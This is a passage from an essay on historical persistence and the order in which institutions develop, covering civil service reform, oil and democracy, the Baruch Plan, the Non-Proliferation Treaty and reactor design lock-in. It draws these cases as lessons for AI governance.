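Other reviewers worry more about what happened between the event and the outcome. Arroyo Abad and Maurer (2021), in *History Never Really Says Goodbye*, complained of vague mechanisms, compressed history and a failure to notice when institutions changed. Voth gave the example of Austrian towns that Ottoman armies had attacked in 1529 and 1683, which later gave more votes to the far-right Freedom Party. These towns had not leaned further right during the twentieth century. The difference appeared only after the party began campaigning against Turkish membership of the European Union in 2005, when the memory of the attacks became politically useful again. Comparing only the sieges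 and recent votes could lead researchers to conclude wrongly that the grievance had influenced voting continuously for centuries.

In *Historical Persistence*, Cirone and Pepinsky (2022) took a more favourable view of the field. In *The Persistence of Historical Persistence*, a post about their review, Cirone noted that many papers do correct for correlation between neighbours. The post also describes a trade-off that better statistics cannot remove. If Dell had ignored altitude, she might have attributed the effects of harsh mountain conditions to the mita. But controlling for roads would have hidden part of the mita's effect, because the mita influenced where people built them. For many variables, researchers do not know whether to control for them, as with altitude, or leave them out, as with roads.

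### Cities that recovered

Early events do not always have lasting effects, even when they are large. In a 2002 paper, Donald Davis and David Weinstein studied how the bombing of Japan in the Second World War affected the country's cities. Some cities lost much of their housing, industry and population, while others escaped almost untouched. Yet most of the damaged cities regained their former place in the ranking of city sizes within about 15 years. Even the atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not greatly change where people lived and worked in the long run.

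Recovery from a shock is evidence that an arrangement is stable, but it does not show how the arrangement came about. In Japan, the effect of the bombing faded and the earlier pattern survived, so whether history mattered there depends on which event is meant. In Arthur's market, a technology far enough ahead can lose many of its users and still attract every new adopter. Its recovery would show how firmly the market had tipped, even if an accident had tipped it.

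Voth took the Japanese case as a sign that natural advantages of location matter most, since flat land and a good harbour would draw people back regardless of history. But railway routes, land titles, skills and the expectation that a city will be rebuilt also survive bombing. These are products of history, so the Japanese evidence alone cannot separate the effects of history from those of location.

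A comparison of Roman towns, which Voth also discussed, comes closer. After Roman rule collapsed, towns in Britain declined almost completely, while those in France survived. When urban life revived in the Middle Ages, British towns were much more likely to grow up in places with good access to the coast or a river. French towns mostly stayed where the Romans had put them, even where better sites were available. The disruption was severe enough to reopen the choice of location only in Britain. By analogy, a financial crisis that bankrupted a leading AI developer might change little if its data centres, engineers and government contracts passed to a similar company.

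Institutions can also leave effects that fade at a moderate pace. After 1989, people who had grown up in communist East Germany were more likely than West Germans to want the state to redistribute income. The economists who found this expected the gap to close within one or two generations. Communism may not explain the whole gap, because the east already differed from the west before 1945. For example, support for the Communists had been higher in the east between the wars.

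### What the historical record leaves out

Effects that lasted are easier to find and publish than effects that vanished. Voth suggested witch-hunting as a test. People in places that persecuted many witches might be expected to view women more negatively today, for much the same reasons that medieval pogroms might predict later antisemitism. Yet Voth knew of no paper reporting such a link, and suspected that researchers could not prove one. If economists tested 200 pairs of unrelated events and outcomes, about ten would look significant by chance. If journals published only those ten, readers would get the impression that the past nearly always matters.

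Persistence studies also need places that the event did not affect. They can compare districts on two sides of a boundary, but they cannot measure the effect of a change that reached every district equally. If one government or company came to control advanced AI everywhere, as in the scenarios that most worry MacAskill, later economists would have no unaffected country for comparison.

Past rulers also lacked the technologies that might make an arrangement permanent. Spanish officials could not replace Andean community leaders with machines that followed orders or stop conscripts from fleeing, and they abandoned the mita when the silver ran out. If MacAskill is right that AGI would slow the decay of institutions, we cannot use history to estimate by how much.

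The history of early institutions is a better guide to the years before AGI arrives, when institutions still depend on people, than to the years after. An early AI law or monopoly that AGI later entrenched would need to survive only until AGI arrived, which may mean decades rather than centuries. About half of the causal claims that Cirone and Pepinsky catalogued concern effects over decades, and persistence for that long is much less surprising.

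## Historical tests of whether institutional order matters

An institution can last for decades even if its timing didn't matter, because countries that adopt it later may catch up. To test whether order matters, researchers compare countries that acquired the same two institutions in different orders. They have most often studied a professional civil service and mass democracy. Many political scientists hold that the civil service should come first, which they call the "state-first" argument. The case for creating an AI inspectorate before developers become powerful is similar, since both arguments hold that an institution should be hard to capture by the time somebody wants to capture it.

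### Paying supporters with public jobs

Samuel Huntington made an early version of the argument in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968). He blamed the poor performance of newly independent African states on rapid democratisation, which undermined the authority of their governments.

Martin Shefter later proposed a more specific mechanism in *Party and Patronage* (1977), which compared Germany, England and Italy. A new party needs activists and voters. If a professional civil service already controls its own hiring, the party has no government jobs to hand out and must attract people with its policies. If mass elections come first, the winners can reward their supporters with government jobs, and they will then oppose any reform that would take those jobs away. In *Political Parties and the State*, Shefter argued that parties' reliance on patronage depends more on their relationship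 with the bureaucracy than on popular political culture.

Some well-known cases fit the idea that institutional order matters. Germany had the core of a modern state by the early nineteenth century, and Japan built a modern bureaucracy soon after opening to the outside world. The American Interest's *Good Government, Bad Government* (2014) contrasts them with Italy and Greece, where politicians still practise clientelism, the exchange of favours for votes. Britain and the United States fall in between, since both had bureaucracies full of political appointees in the early nineteenth century.

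Mizuno and Okazawa (2025) modeled the argument mathematically in *A dynamic theory on clientelism and bureaucratic development*. As a simplified example, suppose a country's civil service has a quality between 0 and 10, and civil service reform wins the governing party ten votes for each point of quality, because better officials run better schools. Handing out jobs wins it 40 votes, so the party will choose reform if quality is above 4. If the country then gives the vote to poorer people, who value a government job more, handing out jobs wins 60 votes, and the party will choose reform only if quality is above 6.

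A country that extends the vote when the quality of its civil service is 5 will switch from reform to handing out jobs. Its leaders then have little reason to invest in the civil service, so quality stays low and handing out jobs remains the better way to win elections. A country that waits until quality reaches 7 will keep reforming. Both end up with a civil service and universal suffrage, but how well the civil service works depends on the order in which they developed, which is path dependence in the strong sense.

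Mizuno and Okazawa also examined data on 108 countries from 1900 to 2000. According to Osaka Metropolitan University's *Democracy first?*, among countries that started with low-quality bureaucracies, those with more experience of universal suffrage tended to have worse institutions at present. The model predicts this correlation, but countries that gave everyone the vote while their bureaucracies were weak may have shared other problems, such as a recent colonial past.

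### Same order, different results

If order decided the outcome, countries that followed the same order should have similar results. Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia all introduced free elections after 1989, before rebuilding the administrations they inherited from communism. In *Runaway State Building*, O'Dwyer (2004) counted the staff of each country's central administration and compared the growth in staff with a World Bank index of government effectiveness, which runs from −2.5 to 2.5.

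| Country | Growth in staff, 1993–2000 | Effectiveness, 1996 | Effectiveness, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 71% | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Poland | 55% | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Czech Republic | 16% | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The governments that hired the most did not become noticeably more effective, which suggests that many of the new posts were rewards for supporters. Most of the Slovak increase came in 1996 and 1997, when the dominant party carried out a self-serving reform of the administration.

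O'Dwyer thought Shefter had underestimated party competition. Czech voters could choose among a manageable number of stable parties, so a government that abused its power faced a credible opposition. Slovakia had one dominant party, and Poland had so many unstable ones that voters could hardly tell whom to blame. Elections came early in all three countries and made patronage tempting, but competition affected how far parties could go. Three countries can't establish a general rule, but they do show that the sequence Shefter described does not always produce runaway patronage.

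### Measuring state strength with land registers

A wider test needs a measure of how strong each state was before it became democratic. In *State First, Then Democracy*, D'Arcy and Nistotskaya (2015) used land registers, from which a government can learn who owns what and therefore whom to tax.

D'Arcy and Nistotskaya argued that most people want good public services, but each would rather let others pay for them. A state that can catch tax evaders makes everyone contribute, but in their theory citizens will not vote to create one, because each would lose the chance to evade. They concluded that rulers have to build such a state before citizens can stop them, and that a country that democratises too early gets stuck with a weak state. In a survey ten years before the Greek financial crisis, 35 per cent of Greeks thought their compatriots were cheating on their taxes, the highest figure in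 Europe. In Sweden, by contrast, the crown began compiling detailed tax registers of peasant households around 1540 and mapping villages and farms in 1628.

D'Arcy and Nistotskaya gave each country points for every year in which it had a state-run land register before it became democratic:

- 0.25 for a written register covering less than three-quarters of the country
- 0.5 for a written register covering more than that
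- 0.75 for a register with maps covering less than three-quarters of the country, or with cruder maps
- 1 for a register with maps covering more than that

Sweden, which they counted as democratic from 1914, scored 335. Greece scored 37, and Benin, Mongolia and Senegal scored zero. (The stated weights would give Sweden about 310, which makes little difference to the contrast.)

One study compared scores for 78 democracies with the quality of their government around 2010, though only 66 countries had enough data for most outcomes. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with infant mortality about 13 per cent lower and government effectiveness 0.16 points higher on the World Bank index. Among the 42 countries with data on school tests, it was associated with an average test result 11 points higher. These comparisons controlled for how democratic each country was, how long it had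 been democratic and how complex its exports were.

The results favour the state-first argument, but the score combines a register's quality with its age. A country with mediocre records for 200 years can match one with excellent records for 50. No natural experiment determined which countries mapped their land early, so whatever made the Swedish crown capable of such a project may also explain why Swedish government works well today. The countries are also not fully independent cases. Sweden and Finland, which share the top score, were one kingdom when the mapping began.

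### The wrong comparison

Denmark had effective state institutions before it became democratic, and it then grew rich, whereas Greece became democratic with a much weaker state. Francis Fukuyama, the best-known recent advocate of building the state before democracy, calls becoming a rich, stable democracy "the road to Denmark". In *One Road to Riches?*, Gjerløw, Knutsen and colleagues (2021) asked whether a country has to build its state first to become one.

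They objected that earlier studies had made the wrong comparison. The fact that Denmark did better than Greece does not show that Greece would have done better to wait. Testing that requires comparing democracy in a weak state with continued autocracy in the same state. Suppose a weak state grows by 1 per cent a year under autocracy and by 1.5 per cent under democracy, while a strong democratic state grows by 2 per cent. Waiting leads to the higher rate only if the autocrat builds a strong state and then gives up power. If the autocrat does neither, growth stays at 1 per cent. Waiting is therefore better on average only if the chance of success is above one half, even if we ignore the years spent waiting.

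Gjerløw and colleagues doubted that the chance is so high. In *State-building prior to democratisation does not enhance economic development*, they argued that autocrats seldom choose to build capable institutions, and that those who do, as in China, are very reluctant to democratise. They added that voters can restrain a bad ruler when officials cannot, so democracy might help most in the weak states supposedly not ready for it.

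Gjerløw, Knutsen and colleagues tested the state-first argument in several ways. They wrote historical case studies of Denmark and Greece and supplemented them with the synthetic control method, which compares a country with a weighted blend of others that resembled it beforehand. They then used data on about 180 countries from 1789 to 2019 to test whether democracy's effect on growth depended on the strength of the state. They also matched similar countries that differed in their institutions. Finally, they sorted countries by whether they had built the state first, democratised first or taken another path. *Stairways to Denmark*, the working paper that preceded their book, describes using these paths to predict growth. None of the tests gave much support to the state-first argument.

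The last test addresses the question of order most directly, because it examines the path a country took as well as the institutions it ended up with. But it measures only economic growth. Gjerløw, Knutsen and Wig (2022) acknowledged in *Democracy Works, Even in Weak States* that their research did not show whether building the state first makes democracy more stable or civil war less likely. Their result is compatible with D'Arcy and Nistotskaya's, since a country could grow equally fast after either path but have worse schools and more corruption after one of them.

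### What has to come first

Whether a democracy survives is closer to the question of who holds power. Andersen and Doucette (2020), in *State First?*, studied up to 119 countries between 1789 and 2015. They separated how much of its territory a government effectively controls from how impartially its officials apply the law, two things that people often combine in the phrase "a strong state". They measured both in the year of each country's first transition to democracy and looked at how often democracy later broke down.

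A country that scored half a point higher on a 0-to-1 scale of administrative impartiality at its transition to democracy had a yearly risk of democratic breakdown about three percentage points lower. A democracy with a 4 per cent yearly risk has a 44 per cent chance of lasting 20 years, compared with 82 per cent for one with a 1 per cent risk. Andersen and Doucette found no reliable effect of control over territory once they allowed for income, oil and the quality of the bureaucracy.

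Countries could also make up for a poor start. The risk of breakdown fell when officials became more impartial after the transition, and it fell by more per point of improvement than the comparison of starting levels would suggest. For this result, it is harder to rule out that stable democracies produce better officials rather than the reverse. Still, if later improvement counts for as much as the starting position, order matters less than what a country does afterwards. The imaginary country that founded its AI inspectorate late could catch up, provided it remained able to reform.

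Even the European history behind the state-first argument may not support it. D'Arcy and Nistotskaya quoted James Madison's advice to "enable the government to control the governed" and only then oblige it to control itself. Møller (2015), in *The Medieval Roots of Democracy*, replied that strong representative institutions already constrained European rulers when they began building large states after the military revolution of the sixteenth century. These institutions checked rulers' power but also gave them channels for using it. In a conference paper, *Democracy First or State First?*, Møller adds that some constitutional traditions survived even where rulers abolished the assemblies. The main contrast is Russia, the only major European country that had never had such assemblies.

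On this account, Europe first limited its rulers, then built strong states, then gave everyone the vote. Sweden's mapmakers would be an example of what a constrained state could do, rather than of the benefits of letting rulers do as they please. The contrast with Russia is only suggestive, because Russia differed from western Europe in many other ways.

Sebastián Mazzuca and Gerardo Munck put less weight on the starting point. Most Latin American countries democratised before they had capable states, and today they combine flawed democracy with middling administration. Mazzuca and Munck denied that the order explains this. They argued that democracy and the state can strengthen each other, and that what matters is whether they do. In Latin America, flawed democracy and weak administration have held each other back. Andersen and Cornell (2018) argued that democracy's effect on the bureaucracy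 depends on the social and economic position of the typical voter, which might explain why democracy helps in some places and not in others.

The effect of early steps depends on how later steps respond to them, as with Pólya's urn and the balancing urn. But Mazzuca and Munck also thought the Latin American situation was stable, so a country can be stuck for reasons other than the order in which it built its institutions.

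### Oil before and after accountable government

Oil is another test of whether order matters, because it brings large new income to countries that already have very different institutions. Norway had democratic institutions before it had oil, while many later petrostates were neither democratic nor well run. *The Resource Curse and Its Potential Reversal* (2012) lists Norway, Australia, Botswana and Canada as countries where natural resources have been good for growth.

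Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, tested whether institutions explain the difference. They distinguished "producer friendly" institutions, under which people get rich by producing things, from "grabber friendly" ones, under which they do better by seizing what others produce. In simplified form, the effect of extra resources on income is

*b* + *cQ*

where *Q* is the quality of institutions. If *b* is negative and *c* positive, resources make a country poorer when *Q* is low and richer when it is high. Mehlum and colleagues found this pattern, contradicting an earlier claim that institutions played no role.

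Their result concerns which institutions accompany the resources, so it supports a claim about order only if those institutions came first. The resources might also have changed the institutions. In *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (2006), Mehlum, Moene and Torvik called this possibility a "double resource curse", in which resources make a badly governed country poorer and then worsen its institutions.

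Democracy is the more relevant outcome for questions about power. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied the effects of falling oil income in 36 countries whose oil production per person peaked between 1960 and 2019 and then fell for at least ten years. The exact year of a peak depends on the geology of many fields and on many investment decisions, so it is hard to predict and unlikely to reflect a plan to democratise.

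For ten years before the peak, democracy scores in these countries followed the average trend for the group. Afterwards they rose, and 15 years after the peak they were about nine points higher on a 100-point scale than that trend predicted. Among countries that peaked after 1980, by which time most exporters had nationalised their oil, the rise was about 13 points. For the six largest producers among these, it was about 20 points, but this figure is very uncertain because there are so few countries. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 countries had higher scores.

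The intermediate steps also fit the theory that rulers with oil can ignore their citizens. Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak and was down by about ten percentage points of national income after ten years. Protests for democracy increased and elections became more competitive, while repression did not rise. Andersen and colleagues were cautious about inferring causation, but the results held when they excluded 13 countries that had a coup, war or other major event around the time of the peak.

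How large the change looks depends on the comparison group. The countries that peaked after 1980 fell behind countries without oil until the peak, then roughly kept pace with them. Much of their gain relative to other oil producers therefore came from no longer falling behind.

This is evidence that governments listen to people whose money they need, which underlies the argument about an intelligence curse. It is weaker evidence that the order of events has a lasting effect. Political power seems to have responded to the flow of revenue within about ten years. If finding oil before democracy fixed a country's politics permanently, a later fall in production would make no difference.

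In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner doubted that oil generally harms democracy. They found the harm largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and argued that even those data are misleading because they include several tiny principalities that happened to survive as separate states. When they corrected for this, the evidence of a curse disappeared. In Latin America, oil producers became democratic, and Venezuela's oil arguably paid for decades of democracy. Smith and Waldner thought the outcome depended on a regime's institutions and the groups that supported it. Earlier institutions could therefore still matter, but there is no simple rule that oil before democracy leads to dictatorship.

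### The plague and the price of labour

The Black Death is Acemoglu and Robinson's best-known example of a shock that turned a small existing difference in institutions into a very large one. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) retells it from the book *Why Nations Fail*. The plague killed 30 to 50 per cent of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, which made workers scarce and raised their wages. In eastern Europe, lords used their power to hold wages down, and serfdom grew stronger. In western Europe they did not, and workers' growing power weakened feudalism.

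If this account is right, a shock can push two similar places in opposite directions, as well as reveal which institutions are stronger. A modest advantage in lordly power in 1300 would then matter more than a large one in quieter times. But the example compares two regions whose later history is well known, and in hindsight it is nearly always possible to find an earlier difference that seems to explain it. The example illustrates how order could matter, but it is a much weaker test than the studies of many countries.

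AI that replaced workers would also lower the price of labour, whereas the plague raised it. Western workers gained after the plague because employers had to compete for them, and this competition weakened western feudalism. Under AI, even countries with the better institutions could not count on it.

### When the shock is AI

When Sweden became a democracy, its government had been mapping land for almost three centuries. The improvements that Andersen and Doucette measured took many years, and so did the recovery of democracy after oil production fell. If AI shifted power within five years, a country with a poor inspectorate might have no time to improve it. Opponents of the inspectorate could act faster, as the Slovak governing party did when it filled posts in the administration in about two years. Nagar and Eaves expect countries' institutions to diverge most if AI advances quickly and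 remains concentrated in a few places, because other governments will have little chance to learn from the leading ones.

AI could also change existing institutions, as oil does in the double resource curse, but more directly. In the nineteenth century, a party that wanted a loyal civil service had to replace clerks one by one, and each clerk had colleagues and a career to protect. A government whose offices ran on AI might change how every office operates with one instruction. An impartial civil service established before AI would then protect citizens only if it also controlled the software that replaced its staff.

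"State first" could be dangerous advice about AI, because a state that used AI to strengthen itself before it became accountable might never need the taxpayers and soldiers on whom European rulers with strong bureaucracies still depended. The evidence from oil is not very reassuring, since democracy recovered after oil revenue fell, and revenue from AI may not fall. Møller's version of the European sequence, in which rulers are constrained before their power grows, is the better model.

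The comparative studies also suggest what kind of inspectorate to build. Andersen and Doucette's results favour one that treats every developer alike over one that merely has access to every data centre. O'Dwyer's suggest that an inspectorate will be easier to keep honest where several developers and several political parties compete than where one developer or one party dominates.

A country without an AI inspectorate still has courts, tax offices and laws made for other purposes, and these will be the first to apply to AI. Nagar and Eaves cite a 2024 study of how American social media platforms handled deepfakes, which are fabricated images or videos of real people. The platforms removed deepfakes reported as copyright violations but left up those reported as privacy violations, because American law had a specific rule for copyright complaints and none for privacy complaints. Which victims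 got help therefore depended on a copyright rule that legislators had written long before anyone could make a convincing deepfake.

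## What nuclear technology shows about control that comes late

Governments began serious talks about controlling nuclear weapons only after two bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. By then the United States had a monopoly on the bomb, and the Soviet Union was working hard to build its own. Civil nuclear power is a less familiar example. By the time most countries chose a reactor design for their power stations, one design already had a long lead.

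### The American plan

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose a system of control. The US State Department asked a group of experts, among them the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, to draft an American position. Their plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, argued that inspectors alone could not stop a government from secretly making bombs in its own plants. It therefore proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. The authority would spread the plants across several countries, so that no single country would inherit them all if the agreement collapsed.

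The financier Bernard Baruch revised this plan and presented it to the commission on 14 June 1946. The speech, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), contains these main terms:

- The authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could endanger world security, and license and inspect the rest.
- It alone could do research on atomic explosives, since only the best-informed body would recognise misuse.
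- One of its earliest tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium.
- No great power could use its veto in the UN Security Council to protect a violator from punishment.
- The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system of control was working.

Baruch defended the ban on vetoes by arguing that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the negotiations and their lessons for AI, argues that the veto mattered much less than Baruch believed, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would be the threat of war. Other countries could make that threat whatever the Security Council decided.

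### Which step should come first

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first outlaw the production, possession and use of atomic weapons. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report kept by the National Library of New Zealand, they would destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. They would consider how to make sure everyone complied only after that, as the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts. Gromyko also insisted on keeping the veto.

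Each side was asking the other to give up its bargaining power first. The United States would have nothing left to trade for inspection once it destroyed its bombs. If the Soviet Union let surveyors in, the Americans would learn how much uranium it had and how far its scientists had got, and could then abandon the process with their arsenal intact. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, complained that its uranium and its scientific progress were the only "two cards" the Soviet Union held, and that Baruch was asking to see both at once. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process.

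The two sides could have moved together in small steps, and an American draft of December 1945 did allow one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. But Zaidi and Dafoe described an obstacle that changing the timetable could not remove. To reassure the Americans, inspections would have had to reveal where the Soviet facilities were, which would also have shown the Americans what to bomb.

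On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's proposals. The Australian Delegation to the United Nations (1946) cabled home that ten countries had voted in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland had abstained, after Gromyko repeated that prohibition should come first. In the *New York Herald Tribune*, Kihss (1946) called the result a triumph for the American plan. Kihss also noted that the two sides had moved closer on one point, since the Soviet government now accepted that inspectors could take day-to-day decisions by majority vote. But the report still had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

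The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence and military planners. One war plan had assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. The two countries had fewer than 20 bombs between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

In Fearon's model of war, a state that expects to lose its advantage has a reason to attack while it still can. Several American generals and some well-known intellectuals called for threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe gave several reasons why the United States held back: the public was tired of war, the country had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, planners did not know where to aim them, and officials thought they had plenty of time. This last reason also weakened the case for a treaty, because officials who expected to stay ahead for many years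 saw little need to give anything up.

### Whether an earlier offer could have worked

Baruch spoke only 11 months after the first atomic bomb test, so the Americans moved quickly by the standards of most regulation. Some people had wanted to start sooner. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin negotiations before it was ready. That September the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned that other countries could catch up within about four years, an estimate that turned out to be very close. They proposed sharing scientific information and setting up international inspections.

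Little came of either proposal. Roosevelt seems mainly to have thought that Bohr might be a security risk. Only the few people who knew about the project could think about how to control its results, and they were busy winning the war and planning the peace.

In 1944 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had a bomb, so an agreement then would not have required either to disarm while facing a rival. Much of the later dispute over the stages for introducing international control would not have arisen. The two countries were also still allies.

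Zaidi and Dafoe nevertheless concluded that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had so many causes that removing one would not have changed the result. Better-informed and better-organised policymaking in 1945 and 1946 would probably have failed too. American officials wanted the bomb to offset the large Soviet army in Europe. Stalin didn't want foreign inspectors in the country and thought Soviet scientists could catch up. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Gromyko said forty years later that "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily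 believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

The changes that Zaidi and Dafoe thought might have made a difference are drastic. They include Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, a Soviet Union content with junior status, rough equality in both nuclear and conventional forces, and leaders far more worried about an arms race. Most concern the rivalry between the two countries rather than the date of the offer.

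This evidence is stronger for 1946 than for 1944. Stalin committed himself fully to a Soviet bomb only after Hiroshima, so an earlier offer would have reached a government that had invested less in building one. But the Soviet Union was already a closed dictatorship in 1944, and any agreement would have needed inspectors there. Bohr might have improved the odds a little, but it is hard to believe that he could have made success likely.

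### A date that became a rank

Governments eventually agreed on controls that accepted the end of the monopoly and tried to limit further spread. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, almost 25 years after the first nuclear test. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which must promise never to acquire such weapons and accept inspections of its nuclear material. The five countries that had tested a device by then may keep their weapons for now, although Article VI obliges them to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith.

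China first tested a nuclear device a little over two years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff of 1 January 1967, so it qualified as a nuclear-weapon state. India tested seven years after the cutoff and could join only by giving up its weapons. Two countries with similar arsenals can have different legal standing because of when they first tested. The negotiators already knew which countries had the bomb when they chose the date, and they set it to include those countries. This fits Capoccia and Kelemen's view, that powerful people usually make the decisive early choices, better than it fits an urn model, in which chance early draws shape later outcomes.

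The five recognised powers can also protect their position, because an amendment to the treaty needs a majority of all members, including all five. India could not become a recognised nuclear-weapon state without their unanimous agreement, even if every other member wanted it to.

The original terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave countries without nuclear weapons some leverage over the five recognized nuclear powers. After 25 years, a conference had to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Fixed periods would have given the countries without weapons regular opportunities to make renewal depend on the five powers' progress toward disarmament. In 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely. In return, the countries without weapons obtained a stronger review process and a statement of disarmament goals, but they could no longer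 threaten to let the treaty expire.

The treaty has been less successful at limiting the bomb to five countries. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has them. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first device in 2006. Being outside the recognised group also became less of a disadvantage for India in 2008, when the main exporters of nuclear equipment exempted it from their rule against selling to countries that do not accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities.

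South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. The treaty may be part of the reason this did not happen, but American protection of its allies, the cost of a weapons programme and public opposition also discouraged countries from building bombs. Researchers cannot separate the effects of these causes because they have only one history to study.

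It is also hard to say how much power the date itself conferred. The five recognised nuclear powers are the five permanent members of the Security Council, and four of them had held their seats since 1945 for reasons unrelated to the treaty. The government in Taiwan held the fifth seat until 1971, so Beijing was recognised as a nuclear power before it gained a veto. Without the treaty, these countries would still be powerful, but they would lack a legal argument for denying nuclear weapons to others.

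### How one reactor design came to dominate

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Ordinary water absorbs some of those neutrons, so the reactor needs enriched uranium. Two early rival designs could run on natural uranium. Britain and France favoured one that used carbon dioxide gas for cooling and graphite to slow the neutrons. Canada chose one that used heavy water, which absorbs far fewer neutrons.

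In the first years of civil nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, used Arthur's model of competing technologies to explain why light-water reactors did instead. He attributed their success largely to early adoption and heavy development. The US Navy, which wanted a compact and reliable reactor for submarines, chose light water and paid for years of engineering before there was any market for nuclear electricity.

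The government then subsidised the move ashore. Hyman Rickover, the navy's reactor chief, supervised Shippingport, which grew out of naval work and in 1957 became the first large American nuclear power station. The United States could also fuel such stations easily, because it already had enrichment plants built to make bombs. From 1963 the two main manufacturers, General Electric and Westinghouse, sold complete stations at fixed prices and lost large sums on them, but the sales gave them experience and persuaded other customers that the technology was ready.

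Exports extended the lead of light-water reactors to other countries. The United States offered European buyers loans and guaranteed supplies of enriched fuel, and its manufacturers licensed their designs to local firms. France abandoned its gas-graphite programme for light water in 1969. Britain held out longer, but the last nuclear station it opened in the twentieth century, Sizewell B, also uses light water.

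A reactor design with a head start can outsell a better one. Suppose each doubling of the number built cuts a reactor's cost by 10 per cent, and that the first light-water reactor costs 100 while the first of a rival design would cost 90. The sixteenth light-water reactor then costs about 66. A buyer who needs one reactor will not pay 90 for the rival, even though the sixteenth rival reactor would cost only about 59. The rival would match light water's price at its eighth unit, but somebody would first have to cover a total extra cost of about 67, roughly the price of one more light-water reactor.

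American reactors became much more expensive in the 1970s, partly because safety requirements grew. Light-water reactors could still keep their lead because operators, suppliers and safety inspectors knew them best. Earlier spending also paid for trained staff and factories, which make the next reactor of the same kind easier to build, although money already spent is not in itself a reason to continue.

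Cowan reported a common view that light water is inferior to other technologies. This is harder to establish than light water's head start, because nobody built the rivals in comparable numbers. Canada's heavy-water reactors often ran very reliably and could refuel without shutting down. Britain's later gas-cooled reactors fared much worse. Dungeness B, which the government's electricity board ordered in 1965, first produced power in 1983. More experience might have solved such problems or shown that the design was simply difficult. As with QWERTY, the evidence that early events produced a lasting standard is stronger than the evidence that the standard was a mistake.

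Governments also cared about more than cost. *Political Designs*, a study of two reactors in post-war France, argues that they were political as well as technical products. Gas-graphite reactors let France make electricity and plutonium for bombs without depending on American enriched uranium. When France changed designs in 1969, it therefore gave up some independence in exchange for a technology with more customers and suppliers.

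### Rules and habits

The dominance of light-water reactors and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's recognition of only five nuclear powers have both lasted for more than half a century, but the obstacles to changing them differ. A government that prefers another type of reactor needs money, engineers and patience, but not the consent of those who own light-water reactors. China, for example, connected a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor to its grid in 2021. India had the money and skill to build a nuclear arsenal, but the treaty does not recognise it as a nuclear power, because any change to that rule needs the consent of the countries that benefit from it.

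AI governance could follow either pattern. If a treaty gave special rights to countries that had trained a sufficiently powerful system before a certain date, and let those countries block amendments, it might preserve their privileged status long after others had caught up. If governments kept buying one company's models because their staff already knew them, a determined government could still pay to switch. The treaty would have the larger effect on who holds power. But a technical lead can also give a country political influence, as when American control of enriched fuel gave Washington influence over which reactors its allies built.

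### Where the comparison with AI fails

The authority proposed in the Baruch Plan would have begun by surveying uranium and thorium, because they were the only known sources of nuclear fuel in 1946. Mines and enrichment plants are large and hard to move, and inspectors can weigh what goes in and what comes out. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. The specialised chips used to train it are more like uranium, since a few companies make them and inspectors could in principle count them. But more efficient training methods reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability, whereas a fission bomb always requires fissile material.

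Dangerous uses of uranium proved hard to separate from harmless ones. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report suggested that engineers could "denature" reactor fuel to make it very difficult to turn into a bomb. This did not work well enough, and Baruch himself warned that the public overestimated it. The problem is worse with AI, because the same model may repair one hospital's software and break into another's.

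In the 1940s governments owned nuclear technology, so a treaty between governments could bind the people who built it. Private companies do most AI development, so an agreement between countries would also have to bind companies that may be able to lobby against it or move. These companies sell AI throughout the economy, so a strict limit, unlike one on nuclear energy in 1946, would take away something many people already use.

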